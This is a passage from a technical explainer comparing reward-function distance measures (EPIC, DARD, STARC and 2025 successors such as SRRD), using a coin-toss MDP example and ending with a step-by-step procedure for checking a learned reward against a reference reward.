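Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, put the recipe in its general form and require the first step to remove redistribution along with shaping. A simple way to do this is to fix any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and compute

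c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s)], where S' has the distribution τ(s,a)

Averaging over successors removes any redistribution of reward among them. Shaping changes V^π by −Φ, so the two value terms cancel the shaping. When the reward is 1 for holding and 0 for tossing, random play has value 5 in every state, so the representative is 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 for holding and 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 for tossing. In the version with a potential of −10 in B, random play has value 15 in B and 5 elsewhere. The representative is then −8 + 13.5 − 5 = 0.5 for holding in A and 10 + 4.5 − 15 = −0.5 for tossing in B. The other state-action pairs also match, so the distance between the two tables falls from 16.2 to zero.

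A user doesn't need to know the transition probabilities but must be able to sample from the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues remark that V^π may come from a different, more convenient environment. This is true for shaping but not for redistribution. If V^π is computed with the worn coin and the average with the fair one, R₁ and R₂ have different representatives, although they are equivalent under the fair coin. Both calculations should therefore use the dynamics of interest.

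The representative is then divided by its size, for which any norm will do, and any distance that agrees with a norm up to constant factors completes the measure. All measures built this way give zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also come with a guarantee in each direction. Let J be the expected return under the true reward R, and let R̂ be the learned reward. If R̂ ranks policy π̂ at least as high as π, then

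J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R,R̂)

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Conversely, there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L · (max J − min J) · d(R,R̂), with another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of everything there is to lose.

EPIC has no such lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues explain why a measure for arbitrary environments can't have one. In an environment where actions have no effect, no policy loses any reward, however different the two reward functions are. This objection doesn't apply to STARC, because it is defined for one particular environment.

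Skalse and colleagues prove that any two measures with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC. But constant factors can matter a great deal in practice, as their experiments suggest. They generated random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, and correlated each measure with the loss of return between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm. Changing the norm raised STARC's correlation to as much as 0.873 and lowered EPIC's to as little as 0.052.

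Large environments add sampling error. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance of three rewards from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, whose correct distance is 2. A random reward fell between them at 1.38. The estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but 0.90 would be impossible to interpret without the others.

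### The coin under all three measures

R₁ and R₂ differ only in the rewards for a toss, which are +2 and −2 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. For EPIC, we use uniform distributions of states and actions. This choice hardly matters here, because neither reward depends on the state the agent leaves, so taking the standard representative only subtracts a constant. The coverage distribution does matter, and the table uses two. The first makes all 18 transitions equally likely, including impossible ones. For it, we assume that a toss to B gives a reward of 0 and that holding gives 1 whatever the next state. The second, random play, draws states and actions uniformly and the next state from the dynamics. The STARC distance uses the square-root norm from the start of this section and is halved so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

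| Measure | Fair coin | Worn coin (A 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, all transitions equally likely | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EPIC, random play | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| DARD, random play | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 |

With the fair coin, a distance of zero is correct for someone who will use the reward in the same environment, because an agent trained on either reward loses nothing. EPIC's bound allows a loss of almost 900 for random play, in a process where no policy can lose more than 10.

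The positive distance is the useful one for someone who expects the dynamics to change. With the worn coin, R₁ and R₂ rank all policies in exactly opposite orders, and a distance of zero computed with the fair coin does not show this. Gleave and colleagues make the same point with two rewards for a small grid, which are an EPIC distance of 0.27 apart. The two rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but when the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a detour to avoid a cliff.

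However, a positive EPIC distance does not reliably show that two rewards rank policies differently. Suppose one reward gives 3 for a coin toss from A that lands on A and 1 for a toss from A that lands on C, a second reward swaps these values, and both give 0 for everything else. The EPIC distance between them is positive, but whatever the coin's bias, both rank policies by how much the agent tosses in A. Skalse and colleagues use a similar pair to show that EPIC can be positive for rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment.

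EPIC can also be almost zero when it should be large. Raise the stakes of the gamble to +10 and −10 in both rewards, and let one pay 1 for holding and the other −1. With the fair coin, one reward makes holding forever the best policy and the other makes it the worst. Their EPIC distance under random play is only 0.07, because the large payouts they share dominate the correlation. R₁ and R₂, which lead to identical behaviour, are eight times as far apart. (This does not contradict EPIC's bound, which grows with the size of the reward.)

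It is therefore better to prepare for new dynamics by computing STARC again under each of them, and testing just one alternative is not enough. With a coin that lands on A with probability p, the average reward for tossing under R₁ is 4p − 2, which exceeds the 1 for holding only when p is above 0.75. The STARC distance is 0 for every p below 0.75 and 1 for every p above it, so a test with p = 0.7 would miss the change at 0.75. The jump is abrupt because only the difference between tossing and holding matters in this example. At p = 0.76, an agent that follows R₂ loses a return of only 0.4, but this is the largest loss possible at that p.

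### Measures from 2025

All these calculations assume that the user can look up the reward of any transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies the case where only a sample of rewards is available. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, fewer than 400 transitions are possible, but EPIC's averages require at least 10,000.

They illustrate the effect with eight states and randomly shaped versions of a constant reward, all of which should have the same representative. When every transition was sampled, EPIC's estimate for one transition was the same for every version. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four terms to the formula so that the averages are based on the transitions in the sample and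 the potentials still cancel. They report that it did better than EPIC and DARD in tests ranging from grids to StarCraft II. But SRRD also removes only shaping and scale, and it gives R₁ and R₂ the same 0.58 under random play.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because it needs a value function, which can take nearly as much computation as a policy. The objection is fair for large environments, although evaluating one fixed policy doesn't require searching for a good one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures mainly for data that already include true rewards, where they remove the need to train a policy.

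Another 2025 paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, uses different distances for different purposes. One is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies under given dynamics, even if they rank all the other policies differently. Another ignores rewards for state-action pairs that no policy can reach. In general, the distance between two rewards should be zero when they are in the same invariance class for whatever the user wants to compute. All the measures in this section ignore scale, for example, which is fine for an agent that maximises return. But a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 holds 73% of the time under R₂ and 88% under 2R₂, so a distance used to predict its choices should leave out the normalisation.

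### A checking procedure

Someone who has a reference reward and wants to know whether a learned reward can replace it could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the dynamics in which the agent will work, as a table of probabilities or a simulator. These may differ from the dynamics behind the training data.
2. Average both rewards over successor states under these dynamics, remove shaping with the value function of one fixed policy, normalise, and compare. If the distance comes from samples, also compute it for a shaped copy of the reference reward and for its negative. These show what "identical" and "opposite" look like at the given level of noise.
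3. Repeat the second step under a range of plausible changes, such as a more and more biased coin, and include events missing from the training data, such as a broken lift. If the distance jumps, look for the state-action pairs where the averages disagree.
4. Train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the reference reward, in the intended environment and in the altered ones. Train another policy on the reference reward for comparison.

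The last step catches errors in the estimated distances, and the second policy helps explain a bad score. If both policies do badly, the problem is probably in the training algorithm. If only the policy trained on the learned reward does badly and the distance was small, the sample may have missed something like the Mirage spot. A good score with a large distance suggests that the two rewards agree on the best policy but not on the second best, which will matter once the best policy is unavailable.

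Outside benchmarks, there is often no reference reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since rewards that agree are more likely to be right. But rewards will also agree if the methods all miss the same thing. Rewards learned only from demonstrations with a fair coin could all set the payouts for A and C to zero, forming a cluster that is wrong about R₁.
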